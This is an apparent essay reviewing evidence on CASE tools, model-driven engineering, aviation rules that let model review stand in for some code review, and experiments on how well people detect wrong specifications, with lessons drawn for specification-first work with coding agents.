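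Individual organisations reported larger gains. Yorkshire Water told Jones that productivity had risen sixfold with a design tool and an application generator. It was delivering three times the function in half the planned time, so the sixfold figure partly depends on how realistic the plan was. A regional French bank reported an 80% fall in failures and a drop in maintenance from 500 to 100 hours a month, and credited both its CASE tool and its own quality checks. Banker and Kauffman (1992), in *Measuring the Development Performance of Integrated Computer Aided Software Engineering (I-CASE)*, studied three pilots and twenty large projects at the First Boston investment bank. They saw potential for productivity to rise by an order of magnitude, but the I-CASE tool was built around reusing existing software.

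The best-documented gains thus came from tools that generated or reused code. Drawing and design tools tended to add work to the design, whether or not they improved its quality, so a team that wanted only speed had little reason to use them. Gonzalez worries that the same is true of writing specifications today.

*The effective use of automated application development tools* (Guinan, Cooprider and Sawyer, 1997), the most detailed study of CASE in use, tracked more than 100 projects at 15 large companies over four years while they were under way, and analysed the 57 that were completed. It measured labour cost per function point, delay against schedule, user satisfaction some months after delivery, and ratings by the managers with a stake in each project.

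Tool use was not directly linked to labour cost or user satisfaction, but heavier use of the tools for building and testing was associated with longer delays. Teams did better when they had general training in development as well as training in the tool. Among teams that made heavy use of both CASE tools and structured methods (set procedures for analysing and designing a system), greater use was associated with higher ratings from managers but also with later delivery.

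In their introduction, Guinan and colleagues describe a "50 percent performance improvement" for these teams. This appears to misstate another of their results, that tool and method use accounted for 51% of the variance in managers' ratings. Variance explained measures how closely tool use tracked the differences between projects, not how large those differences were. The researchers also had schedule data for only 29 projects and used eight measures of tool use to predict each outcome, so chance could have produced part of the apparent fit. IBM and Boeing funded the work, and IBM published it in its own journal. Because IBM was promoting a CASE framework at the time, the unfavorable results are more credible than favorable ones would have been.

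### Why use stayed shallow

Writers on CASE blamed its problems on the effort of learning the tools, the rigid methods they came with, tools that did not work together, diagrams that went out of date, and the decline of the mainframe. The data support some of these explanations much better than others.

**Learning cost.** Kemerer argued that firms gave up too early because performance usually falls when people adopt a complex tool and recovers only after several projects. He proposed measuring this with a model in which output depends on labour, equipment and the knowledge a team has built up:

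Kₜ = λKₜ₋₁ + qₜ

Here K is knowledge, q is the output of the current period, and λ is the share of earlier knowledge that survives. If λ were 0.8, a team that did no CASE work for three periods would keep about half of what it had learned (0.8³ = 0.51). One user similarly told INPUT in 1988 that without a great deal of experience, "what is learned is soon forgotten".

The explanation is plausible, but nobody had good figures for it. Kemerer found no published data on the learning curve for CASE, and the industry's estimates contradicted each other. One firm predicted that productivity would recover in about six months, while another said integrated tools would take more than a year. In a survey of people who used back-end tools, more than a third claimed full proficiency within two months. Some cases do fit his account. One organisation told Jones that it had invested about £300,000 in an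 I-CASE product over 18 months before it stopped generating applications with it and kept it for early planning. Its technical manager had no complaint about the tool, but the department had underestimated the costs and the need for training. Of the obstacles that held CASE back, the learning curve is probably the one that coding agents reduce most.

**Rigid methods.** CASE tools set rules for how to analyse and diagram a system. INPUT thought CASE would succeed only if all the developers in an organisation followed one method, and it doubted that they would. A vice president at a large discount stockbroker told INPUT that he planned to use CASE as an incentive. His programmers wanted to work on personal computers, and he would let them if they accepted standard procedures. He expected most of the gain to come from the procedures.

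The measurements tend to support his view. Guinan and colleagues found that teams that made little use of structured methods had less satisfied users and higher labour costs. That is evidence against the idea that strict methods made completed projects worse. It is weaker evidence on why people avoided the tools, because developers who disliked a tool's method could stop using it. Guinan and colleagues suggest that many tools enforced conventions their users did not follow.

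**Tools that did not connect.** The evidence here is stronger because it comes from several sources. GAO found no established standard for linking CASE tools from different vendors, even though people had been working on about 250 such standards in 1986, 19 of which dealt directly with CASE. Many products used private interfaces that shut out competitors' tools. Survey respondents named poor integration as one of the main problems with CASE, and tool use on real projects fits their complaint. Guinan and colleagues found that use of the design tools fell sharply after the design stage and that overall tool use fell too, although they had expected developers to move on to the building tools. Many teams seem to have left the design in one program and continued the work elsewhere.

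**Stale diagrams.** Specifications could also decay when programmers changed generated code by hand without updating the diagrams. This explanation is the most relevant to specification-first coding, but it has the least data behind it. None of these surveys counted how often diagrams and code disagreed, and Guinan and colleagues excluded maintenance, when most of the damage would happen.

Circumstantial evidence suggests that the problem was common. In 1988, INPUT reported that large departments spent 60% to 70% of their development effort on existing systems, and that any written documentation was almost certainly out of date. It warned that if a design tool did not make changes easier, developers would soon discard it and go back to leaving their changes undocumented. In 1993, about 30% of the departments INPUT interviewed used CASE tools for maintenance, and in most cases these were little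 more than debugging aids. If developers made most changes without the design tools, many designs probably went stale. Researchers later studied the problem more directly in model-driven engineering, which took up the same idea.

Most CASE tools served central departments that built large systems on mainframes or minicomputers. By 1993, firms were moving new work to client/server systems, in which desktop computers share tasks with a central server. INPUT counted more than 400 combinations of operating system, database and screen interface that a toolmaker then had to choose among. Business departments were also taking over decisions about software, and they preferred quick results and ready-made packages to long investments in design.

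This shift helps explain why the market slowed in the early 1990s and why established vendors struggled to recover. But CASE tools already had trouble fitting into people's work before then. In 1988, when mainframes still dominated, use was shallow and most adopters had got no further than a pilot. INPUT itself judged in 1991 that training, planning and organisational habits were holding CASE back more than the technology was.

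### Whether anyone read the diagrams

These studies mostly measured who bought the tools, how often they used them and how much software they produced. They seldom recorded who reviewed a design, and none tested whether reviewers would find errors planted in diagrams. Daily use of diagramming tools therefore does not show whether a department reviewed its designs carefully or filed them unread.

Guinan and colleagues came closest to measuring the quality of what a reviewer would read, by asking developers to rate their own design documents at the end of the design stage. Teams with better-rated documents used CASE tools less, which surprised the researchers. In interviews, many developers said that people had expected too much of CASE, and that this had made them less willing to use it. The result suggests that teams could produce designs they thought good without the tools, but developers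 are poorly placed to notice what they have left out of their own documents.

In theory, diagrams would also involve the people who wanted the software. If they could follow the design, they could correct it early, and the finished system would need fewer changes. Jones thought front-end tools that encouraged users to take part should have this effect, but he found no data showing that they did. In the survey with 46 CASE users, departments used the tools most for representing and analysing designs and least for coordinating the people on a project. That pattern fits a tool for the person making the diagram better than one for a group reviewing it.

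The clearest account of a specification going unread comes from a large defence contractor that INPUT interviewed in 1988. Documentation took 35% to 40% of the hours on its projects. Several months after the contractor delivered one working system, the customer asked for an updated version of the original requirements. The design had changed many times, so the update took two years and cost $2 million. The customer never looked at the new specification. The director who told this story was lobbying the Defense Department to require fewer documents, so he had a reason to pick an extreme case. Still, the project would have counted as a success in a survey that measured only whether specifications were kept up to date.

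## Surveys and case studies of model-driven engineering since 2001

Model-driven engineering (MDE) revived the central idea of CASE, that people would work on a design and a generator would write the code. In 2001 the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body, published the first version of its model-driven architecture. OMG wanted models precise enough for software to transform them automatically from one stage of development to the next. It also manages the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a family of standard diagrams that became the best-known notation for such models. The CASE surveys had seldom recorded who read a design or whether it still matched the code. Researchers who studied modelling after 2001 learned more about both, mostly by asking developers.

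### From model to code, and what a hand edit does

The model that an MDE generator turns into code may be a UML diagram or a text in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small language for one kind of software. Suppose an online shop describes its orders in a DSL, and one line of the model reads:

```
refund: allowed from paid
```

The generator turns every line of this kind into a function that checks the order's state and then changes it:

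```
def refund(order):
    if order.state not in ["paid"]:
        return "rejected"
    order.state = "refunded"
```

Anyone who knows this fixed rule can read the line and know what the code will do.

Now the shop decides to stop giving refunds after 30 days. The DSL cannot express a time limit, so a programmer adds a check to the generated function by hand. Two months later, an analyst changes the model to allow refunds on shipped orders as well. The generator regenerates the function, which deletes the 30-day check. A reviewer who compares the old and new models sees only the intended change, because the time limit was never in either.

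The team could stop running the generator, but then the model would go out of date and mislead its readers. It could keep handwritten code in separate files that the generator doesn't overwrite, but a reviewer would then have to read those files as well as the model. Adding time limits to the DSL takes the most work at first, but it is the only remedy of the three that keeps the model complete. Unlike the generator, a coding agent can read the existing function before changing it, so it may keep the check. If it regenerates the code from the specification alone, it will lose the check as the generator did.

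### How many developers used models

The largest survey, reported in *On the use of software design models in software development practice* (Gorschek, Tempero and Angelis, 2014), collected answers from 3,785 developers in the spring of 2009. About 49% said design models guided them less than 10% of the time when they wrote code, and only 11% said more than 75% of the time. Even a casual whiteboard sketch counted as a model. The question came last in a survey about other aspects of programming, so enthusiasts for modelling are unlikely to have been over-represented.

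More experienced developers used models slightly less often. Among those with more than 12 years of programming experience, 52% never or rarely used models, compared with 42% of those with less than three years.

Petre (2013) interviewed 50 professional developers, each from a different company, for *UML in Practice*. Thirty-five didn't use UML at all. Eleven used it selectively and informally, and three used it to generate code. One drew the diagrams after finishing the design, to satisfy whoever was paying. None said their company currently used UML throughout development. Two came from companies that had once committed to doing so and had spent money on tools and training, but only parts of those companies still used it.

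Whittle, Hutchinson and Rouncefield (2014) concluded in *The State of Practice in Model-Driven Engineering* that MDE was widespread, which seems to conflict with these results. They surveyed 450 practitioners and interviewed 22 more at 17 companies in nine industries. But they were looking for people with experience of MDE, and they advertised the survey on software engineering mailing lists and OMG's own website. Their sample can show that many industries used MDE somewhere, but not what share of developers used it. Even these practitioners seldom generated whole systems and mostly used MDE for key parts.

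Modelling specialists also saw little progress. After Petre's paper came out, Modeling Languages' *UML adoption in practice* compared it with a 2006 survey and concluded that nothing had changed except the number of research papers. Its author believed the same was true of MDE in general.

### Who read the models

Clients were supposed to be among the readers of UML diagrams. Two developers told Petre that they had adopted UML on past projects because the client asked for it. Both described the experience as disastrous, because the clients couldn't understand the detailed diagrams and refused to sign them off. A third developer objected that a customer "would be asked to sign off something that he isn't able to comprehend".

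The clients who refused to sign helped the developers, because everyone then knew that nobody had validated the design. When a client signs without understanding the design, the developers get no such warning, and interviews with them would rarely uncover the problem. The refusals therefore show that some readers couldn't follow the models, but not how many others approved models they hadn't understood.

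Earlier surveys that Petre summarises suggest that the difficulty was common. Dobing and Parsons questioned 171 UML users in 2003 and 2004, and 55% said UML was at best moderately successful for communicating with clients. In Nugroho and Chaudron's 2007 survey of 80 professionals, 29% said that hard-to-understand models caused implementation problems often or very often, and another 64% said they sometimes did.

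Some teams produced models mainly to show that they had them. One of Petre's interviewees used a type of UML diagram primarily to please auditors, and companies that added UML after the design was finished usually gave the job to a junior member of the team. Petre also cites the researcher Jorge Aranda, who interviewed about 100 people at small firms, Microsoft and IBM. Only one of the firms made much use of UML. Its analysts produced the diagrams largely for contractual reasons, and the diagrams were mostly ignored in the rest of the development process.

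Managers could also misjudge models. Some software architects told Whittle and colleagues that they sometimes made their models more complicated than necessary, because their managers took a simple model as a sign that nobody had thought it through. Managers who treat complexity as evidence of careful thought give architects a reason to make models harder to review.

Models worked better when developers used them to talk to each other. In Gorschek and colleagues' survey, 95 people volunteered that they used models to communicate or coordinate with other developers. Petre's selective users kept their diagrams small and changed them to suit the audience. One found UML especially helpful in international teams, where a shared notation made up for limited skill in a shared language. In these settings, the person who drew the diagram could usually explain it and correct misunderstandings on the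 spot, whereas a client reading a finished document had much less help.

Behaviour-driven development (BDD) tried to avoid unfamiliar notation by writing tests in plain language that business people could read. A scenario for the shop might read: "Given an order paid 31 days ago, when the customer asks for a refund, then the shop refuses it." A tool such as Cucumber matches each phrase to a piece of test code and runs it. If a later change removes the 30-day limit, the test should fail, so the scenario is less likely than a diagram to become outdated unnoticed. But the reader has to trust the test code behind the phrases, which might check only that a refusal message appeared and not whether the money was sent. Petre's interviews give some support for the choice of plain language. Most of the selective UML users worked with use cases, which many described as stories or short texts for discussing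 requirements with stakeholders, while only one found the corresponding UML diagrams useful. But this is evidence about conversations, so it doesn't establish that business people read scenario files in a code repository.

### Whether the models stayed current

In a 2007 survey of 113 practitioners by Forward and Lethbridge (also summarised by Petre), 68% agreed that keeping the model up to date with the code was a problem, the most widely shared complaint about model-centred development. In another survey, Nugroho and Chaudron found that teams rarely used systematic methods to keep models and code consistent.

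Gorschek and colleagues concluded that developers seldom updated their models after creating them. The survey had no question about updating, so this conclusion rests on optional comments and has weaker support than the findings on how many people used models. Of the 1,707 people who wrote a comment, 72 said they used models only at the start and didn't keep them, and 22 said that models went out of date very early. These comments are good evidence that some developers let models lapse, but the researchers didn't compare models with code to see how often they differed.

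Many people kept models from going out of date by discarding them. Petre's selective users worked with a diagram for as long as it helped them, and many then set it aside or threw it away. This leaves future reviewers with only the code to read, as spec-first work with a coding agent does.

Keeping a model took much more commitment. One of Petre's interviewees thought a team would "need to use it all the way, in order to maintain sync". Another documented the whole structure of a client's software in pages of UML, with thousands of words of explanation in a wiki. Presenting it took several days, and he doubted that anyone would maintain it.

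Hand edits like the one in the refund example happened in practice. Whittle and colleagues describe a company that required its developers to use a commercial MDE tool. The developers couldn't make the tool fit the way they worked, so they altered it, edited the generated code, and bypassed the tool when they had to.

### What made MDE worth its cost

Faster coding was a weaker reason to adopt MDE than its promoters had suggested. Whittle and colleagues cite Mohagheghi and Dehlen's 2008 review of industrial experience, *Where Is the Proof?*, for productivity changes ranging from a 27% loss to an 800% gain. This range reflects the variety of projects and measurements more than what a new adopter should expect. In Whittle and colleagues' own study, most companies seemed to gain between 20% and 30%, which the cost of training and reorganisation could easily cancel.

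*Empirical assessment of MDE in industry*, an earlier paper by Hutchinson, Whittle and colleagues from the same research project, drew on a year of questionnaires and interviews. It dealt with the same trade-off, in which generating code saves effort but people have to build the models first and may have to join handwritten code to the generated code. According to mcraveiro's *The State of MDE Adoption*, the researchers admitted that how context determines which effect prevails "is simply not known".

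Successful companies mostly used small domain-specific languages (DSLs) for narrow areas they understood well, although the usual advice at the time was to invest heavily in models that covered a broad field. Some built a DSL and its generator in as little as two weeks. A narrow language can leave out anything its users don't need to express, which makes models shorter and easier to check. However, most projects needed several such languages, and making them work together was hard.

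The best example of lasting use is a large printer manufacturer that had used MDE for ten years. When it started, people saw software as the bottleneck in bringing new printers to market. Ten years later, the company reported that it no longer was. The bottleneck gave the company a reason to persist through the difficulty of learning MDE, which a firm hoping for 20% faster coding did not have. By contrast, a global software consultancy had used MDE successfully for many clients in specialised fields but thought it too unlikely to succeed in its own general work.

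How a company introduced MDE also mattered. It usually spread from small teams that noticed they kept writing similar code, while orders from senior management tended to fail unless developers already supported the idea. The small teams had most trouble later, when the company tried to unite their efforts. Hutchinson, Rouncefield and Whittle (2011) studied three companies in *Model-Driven Engineering Practices in Industry* and likewise stressed organisational and managerial factors over technical ones.

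The people Whittle and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how many developers could adapt to MDE. One company that had to retrain hundreds of programmers said many couldn't get used to thinking in abstract terms, but others put the share who couldn't at only a few percent. These are impressions, and most interviewees were positive about MDE, so the study is more reliable on what successful users had in common than on why others gave up.

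One case in the study shows how generated code can make oversight more expensive. An organisation needed official certification for code in a government information system. Commercial generators had produced inefficient, hard-to-read code, and the cost of certifying it rose eightfold. People had moved their design work to the models, but the certifiers still had to examine the code. The aviation industry found a way to relieve reviewers of part of that work.

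### Exact models in embedded control software

Embedded control software runs inside machines such as aircraft, cars and nuclear plants, reading sensors and adjusting equipment many times a second. Engineers commonly design it as block diagrams in Simulink, the MathWorks program from Piskala's car-making example, or in SCADE, a similar tool from Ansys.

SCADE grew out of a collaboration in the mid-1990s between a research laboratory in Grenoble and a software company, with support from Airbus and the electrical firm Merlin Gerin. Colaço, Pagano and Pouzet, in *Scade 6*, explain how its language gives every diagram exactly one meaning. Each signal is a sequence of values over time, and each block computes a new sequence. A block that smooths a sensor reading by averaging it with the previous one looks like this as text:

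```
average = x -> (x + pre x) / 2.0
```

Here `pre x` is the previous value of x, and the arrow says what to use at the very first step, when there is no previous value. In mathematical form:

average₀ = x₀, and averageₙ = (xₙ + xₙ₋₁) / 2 for n ≥ 1

For readings of 4, 6 and 10, the block produces 4, 5 and 8.

The sentence "output the average of the current and previous readings" doesn't specify what to output at the first step, when there is no previous reading, and a reader could easily miss the gap. If an engineer leaves out the starting value in SCADE, the first output is undefined, and the compiler will not generate a program whose final output depends on it. Other checks reject diagrams in which signals depend on each other in a circle or arrive at incompatible times. These checks catch several kinds of error that a reviewer would otherwise have to find, though a diagram that passes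 them can still describe the wrong behaviour.

SCADE's notation also suited its readers, because control engineers had drawn block diagrams for decades before SCADE gave the diagrams an exact meaning. UML suited clients less well. One of Petre's interviewees complained that it forced him to draw programming concepts when he needed to map the client's business, so some of the client's ideas were missing from the diagram and things the client had never mentioned appeared in it.

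Working on embedded software did not by itself lead developers to use models. In the survey by Gorschek and colleagues, 46% of embedded developers never or rarely used them, compared with 49% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. But the survey may have missed many Simulink and SCADE users. Its respondents were people who programmed in object-oriented languages, and its example of a design model was UML. Many people who draw control diagrams are engineers who may not think of themselves as programmers.

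### How aviation rules let model review replace some code review

DO-178C is the main guidance for showing that aircraft software meets safety rules. It assumes that people write requirements as text, write code by hand, and then check each against the other. DO-331, a supplement published with it in December 2011, allows teams to use models. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, recognises both documents in its circular *AC 20-115D*. Companies don't have to use this method, but those that do must follow it in all applicable respects.

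TASKING's *DO-331/ED-216 Model-Based Development and Verification Supplement* explains that under DO-331, a specification model can replace the high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and a design model can replace the low-level ones, which are detailed enough to code from. The team also needs the requirements from which it developed the model, so reviewers have something separate to check the model against.

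Simulation helps with that review. According to MathWorks' *Qualified Model Verification*, DO-331 allows teams to use it to show that a design model complies with the high-level requirements, is accurate and consistent, and uses correct algorithms. The team needs repeatable test cases and procedures and a record of the results, so just running the model and watching it isn't enough.

The largest saving comes from the generator. MathWorks (2024) says that a team can skip checking that its code agrees with the design model if the generator has reached Tool Qualification Level 1 (TQL-1), the highest level. Reviewers can then concentrate on the model. This works only if engineers make every change in the model rather than in the code. Ansys' *Efficient Verification of Safe Space Software with ECSS-E-ST-40C and ECSS-Q-ST-80C*, which concerns the equivalent standards for spacecraft, says that SCADE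 users can generate source code without verifying it but may not modify it. Under this rule, nobody could add a 30-day refund limit to the code by hand, so a later run of the generator couldn't remove one.

Qualification is expensive because the generator could insert an error into every system built with it. Taft, Richa and Toom describe the work in *Building Trust in a Model-Based Automatic Code Generator*, using a generator that reads Simulink models. One of the simplest Simulink blocks, "gain", multiplies a signal by a constant. The team must specify how the generator should translate the block and check that the resulting code multiplies the right variable by the right constant. It must then repeat this for lists and tables of numbers, different number formats, and different ways of rounding. There are more than a hundred types of block. Taft and colleagues estimate that qualifying a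 100,000-line generator the traditional way would cost about $5 million, and they propose building automatic checks into the generator to reduce the cost.

SCADE's generator, KCG, is about half that size. Colaço and colleagues report that the rules for a valid model fill about 100 pages and the detailed design more than 1,000. One team implements the generator from these documents, and a separate team tests it against them. Simulink is defined less exactly than SCADE's language, which makes building a generator for it harder. AdaCore's competing product, QGen, therefore accepts only a "safe subset" of Simulink (Aviation & Defence Universe, *Collins Aerospace Selects AdaCore's QGen Code Generator to Streamline Model-Based Development*).

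These requirements apply in full only to Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic. Thales, for example, qualified its own generator one level lower, at TQL-2, for software that regulators would assess at Level B (Aviation Today, *Thales Develops, Verifies Autocode Generator Using AdaCore Tool*, 2017).

Even with a TQL-1 generator, some checks on the code remain necessary. AdaCore's *TQL 1 Qualification of a Model Based Code Generator* (2016) lists the savings as some of the code review, low-level testing, and coverage analysis (measuring how much of the code the tests have exercised). Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, notes that measuring coverage on the model doesn't by itself remove the need to measure it on the generated code. Both companies have a commercial interest in this question, but their statements are compatible because AdaCore's savings depend on the generator's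 qualification.

A language model couldn't qualify in the same way. AdaCore says that a TQL-1 tool's requirements define all its translation rules, and nobody can write such a list for a language model. Taft and colleagues mention another approach that might suit coding agents better. A team can leave the translator unqualified and use a separate tool to verify, after each translation, that the code is equivalent to the source model. The checking tool can be qualified at a lower level because it can miss an error but can't introduce one. The proofs can be difficult, and the specification needs an exact meaning, as with Djinnlang.

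All of this concerns verification, and the model may still describe the wrong thing. MathWorks' *Airbus Helicopters Accelerates Development of DO-178B Certified Software with Model-Based Design* reports that Airbus Helicopters rarely had trouble with coding or testing, but its engineers sometimes misread a requirement and built a system that "behaved correctly but not as intended". The company estimated that up to 90% of the problems it found late in development came from the specification and design. This is a seller's account of a satisfied customer, and counting only late problems leaves out coding errors that tests had already caught. Still, the estimate is what one would expect of a mature organisation, because once it is good at making code match the design, most remaining errors are in the design.

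Colaço and colleagues say that companies have used SCADE and KCG in about a hundred avionics systems at the highest safety level. Two of the three work for SCADE's maker, but the number is still strong evidence that regulators accept the method and that manufacturers find it worth paying for. It is much weaker evidence about how well people read models, because it doesn't measure how many errors the model reviewers missed or how many they would have caught by reading the code instead.

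### What separated lasting use from abandonment

The printer manufacturer kept using MDE for ten years, and nothing in the account suggests that it had a generator qualified to aviation standards. Modelling can evidently last without one. It does seem to need a field narrow enough for a small language, people who already think in that language's terms, and a business problem that justifies the cost. The generator also has to cover enough of their work that they don't keep editing its output. The company that forced a commercial tool on its developers did not meet this last condition. The UML projects that clients refused to approve failed because the readers couldn't use the notation.

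More is needed before people can stop checking the code. The aviation cases combined a language with exact meaning, a generator that an independent team had tested rule by rule, and a ban on editing the output. Reviewers knew the notation, could watch the model run, and had separate requirements to compare it with. Their companies also had to show a regulator evidence of the checking. These conditions usually occurred together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The exact meaning and the trustworthy generator seem indispensable, because without them a correct model doesn't imply correct code. The regulator may matter nearly as much, since it gives a company a reason to keep paying for careful review after the novelty has worn off.

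Today's specification-first tools meet the conditions for wide use better than model-driven engineering did, because they work in ordinary language, suit almost any field and are easy to try. But they meet hardly any of the conditions that allowed aviation engineers to leave generated code unread.

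## Experiments on whether people can spot a wrong specification

The aviation cases don't show how many errors reviewers miss. Experimenters can measure this by giving people specifications with known faults and counting the faults they find. In the experiments so far, people did badly when they had to judge a rule from its text and much better when they could see what it meant in a particular case.

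### One-line specifications of Python functions

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers, to judge postconditions written by language models. Each postcondition was an assertion, a line of code that checks a condition while the program runs and raises an error if it is false.

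The researchers chose 26 short functions from a standard set of programming exercises and paired each with one correct and one incorrect postcondition. Each participant judged ten items, each containing a function's code, a description of what the function should do, and one postcondition, usually with a comment explaining it. Participants had to assume the code was right and decide whether the postcondition described it correctly.

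The participants recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions as correct, but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, which is about as many as a coin toss would have caught. They could still tell the two kinds apart to some extent, since they accepted 74% of the correct postconditions and 51% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

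The gap was widest for a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. This is the incorrect postcondition, with the variables renamed:

```
assert result == sorted([v for v in list1
    if v in list2 and result.count(v) == 1])
```

The assertion is wrong because it doesn't remove repeats from the first list, but it looks right because each part seems to match a word in the description. It sorts the values, keeps only those that appear in both lists, and has a count of 1 that seems to enforce "unique". The count only checks that a value appears once in the result. If `list1` is [1,1,2] and `list2` is [1,4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion builds [1,1] from the first list, compares it with [1], and raises an error. Both worked examples in the description pass the assertion because neither has a repeat in its first list.

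Only 10% of the people who saw this postcondition recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it. These percentages are rough because only about 14 people on average judged each postcondition. People were less ready to approve the postconditions for a function that matches parentheses, where 82% spotted the incorrect one and only 18% accepted the correct one.

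The correct postcondition for the shared-elements function always accepts an empty list, the same gap as in the GPT-4 specification in Lahiri's example. "Correct" in this experiment therefore means sound, and the 74% figure doesn't measure whether people noticed missing requirements.

Participants rated completeness separately. For the correct postconditions, their ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with an independent measure of how many bugs each postcondition could catch. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness, but that seems generous given this result.

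The experiment was originally designed to test the comments. The researchers preregistered the prediction that comments would help, but overall they didn't. Even comments that described the postcondition exactly gave no significant improvement over having none. Accuracy was 54% with comments that left out part of the postcondition and 63% with no comment, but the only significant difference in accuracy was between incomplete and exact comments. People were more confident with an incomplete comment than with none.

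Ten more programmers talked through their reasoning on five postconditions each. Most started from the description or comment, and many compared it with the postcondition clause by clause. This exposes a missing clause, but it works badly on the shared-elements example, where every clause has a counterpart in the description. Participants often came up with an input that would make a postcondition fail. They usually did this to confirm a suspicion they already had, so they would have little reason to try it on a postcondition that looks right.

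This may also explain why people in the main experiment spent an average of 123 seconds on the incorrect postconditions they caught and 97 seconds on those they accepted. Slower reading might catch more errors, but people who were already suspicious would also have taken longer to check.

Programming experience did not predict accuracy, so assigning senior developers to the job might not help much. The postconditions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models probably write fewer incorrect ones. The remaining errors could be harder to spot, though, if the obvious ones disappear first.

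### What these rates would mean for a whole document

Suppose 100 of a specification's 1,000 clauses are wrong, and a reader judges each clause as accurately as these programmers did. The reader accepts 665 of the 900 right clauses and 51 of the 100 wrong ones, so about 7% of the accepted clauses are wrong. The reader objects to the other 235 right clauses and 49 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the objections are justified.

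In general, let p be the share of clauses that are wrong, a the chance that the reader accepts a right clause, and d the chance that the reader detects a wrong one. Then:

wrong share of accepted clauses = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)a]

justified share of objections = pd / [pd + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

With a = 0.739 and d = 0.490, these formulas give:

| Clauses that are wrong | Accepted clauses that are wrong | Objections that are justified |
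|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 10% | 7% | 17% |
| 30% | 23% | 45% |

Reading does more good if someone investigates each objection and resolves it correctly. In the 10% example, 51 of the 1,000 clauses would then still be wrong, about half the original number. But most of the work would go into the 235 mistaken objections. A reviewer whose objections are wrong five times out of six may become reluctant to raise them. A coding agent might also act on a mistaken objection and rewrite a correct clause.

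The same rates can be applied to the 16 acceptance criteria Kiro wrote for Böckeler's small bug. If 10% of such criteria were wrong, the document would contain 1.6 wrong ones on average. The reader would catch about half of those and object to nearly four correct ones.

These figures are illustrations, and nobody has established that 10% of clauses in real specifications are wrong. The calculation applies rates from short Python assertions to other kinds of text. Half the postconditions in the experiment were incorrect, and people may look less hard for errors when errors are rarer. They would then make fewer mistaken objections but also catch fewer real errors. The calculation also leaves out missing requirements, since a reader can't accept or reject a clause that isn't there.

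It also treats every clause as equally difficult, which matters when a team adds a second reader. If two readers made independent mistakes, about 5% of the clauses they both accepted would be wrong, compared with 7% for one reader. But nearly everyone missed the fault in the shared-elements postcondition, so two readers' mistakes would probably overlap.

### Rules that let a robot lose

Reviewers may also have to judge whether a set of rules excludes every bad outcome. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 people and a simple game of capture the flag, in which a robot had to reach a flag on a grid and bring it home without running into an opponent. Participants saw the starting positions and a set of rules for the robot's movements, and had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win.

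The rules were in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must be true and when. In this notation, F[0,20] means "at some time between steps 0 and 20", and G[0,20] means "at every time between steps 0 and 20". A simplified rule for the game might be:

F[0,20](at flag) and F[0,40](at home)

If the robot starts at home, it can satisfy the rule by reaching the flag and staying there, even though the rule seems to require it to return. Being at home at step 0 already satisfies the second half. The robot could also run into the opponent on the way, because the rule doesn't mention opponents. A reader who imagines one plan in which the robot fetches the flag and returns safely may approve the rule without looking for plans that lose.

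Each participant judged 30 cases and could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could satisfy them, or that some permitted plans would lose. The average score was 45%. Half the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Most answers were correct for valid rules but wrong for rules that allowed the robot to lose.

People who were more familiar with formal methods tended to give somewhat more correct answers (the correlation was 0.28). But the 13 people who were familiar with these methods were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that experience of looking for ways to break rules, as auditors do, may be more useful than experience of writing them.

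Participants saw the rules as formulas, as indented English text, or as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. Each rule is easier to read in words than in symbols, but the reader still has to work out everything the rules allow. Today's tools rely on ordinary language to make specifications reviewable, and this result suggests that plain wording alone may not make reviewers more accurate.

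Siu and colleagues also reviewed experiments with people trained in formal notations. In a class on the specification language Z, participants identified the meaning of symbols correctly 89% of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time. Other researchers asked students and specialists whether particular sequences of events satisfied a temporal-logic rule. These participants scored higher than those in the robot experiment, but Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a similar bias towards saying yes. Deciding whether one sequence fits a rule is also easier than judging every sequence the rule allows.

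The robot experiment probably overstates how badly an engineer would do with rules for a familiar machine, because it used unfamiliar rules in an artificial game and most participants had no relevant training. But there was little evidence that people can interpret this kind of specification. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers published between 2012 and 2022 that claimed they can, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

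### Why particular cases help

A tool can ask about one input instead of asking whether a whole description is right. TiCoder, from researchers at Microsoft and two universities, has a language model write several candidate programs and several tests. It then looks for a test that splits the programs as evenly as possible. If p programs pass a test and f fail it, the test's score is the smaller number divided by the larger:

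score = min(p, f) / max(p, f)

With six programs, a 3–3 split scores 1 and a 6–0 split scores 0. TiCoder shows the user the highest-scoring test and discards the programs that conflict with the answer. For a function that recognises lowercase words joined by an underscore, the test might be whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. If the user answers no, TiCoder removes every program that accepts more than two words.

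Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested this with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. Each task offered five programs, only one of them correct. Participants did one task with no help. In another, they saw two tests with proposed outputs and said whether each should pass. In a third, they saw only the inputs and supplied the outputs themselves. They completed 40% of the tasks correctly without help, 84% when they judged proposed outputs, and 64% when they supplied the outputs. The improvement from supplying outputs was not statistically significant compared with no help.

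A mistake in one task suggests why supplying outputs was harder. The function had to return the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6] the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it.

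In another task, however, both proposed outputs were wrong, and everyone rejected them. One test expected the underscore function to accept "Hello_world" despite its capital H. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment caught only half the incorrect postconditions, so a wrong example may be much easier to spot than a wrong rule. The comparison is loose because the tasks and participants differed.

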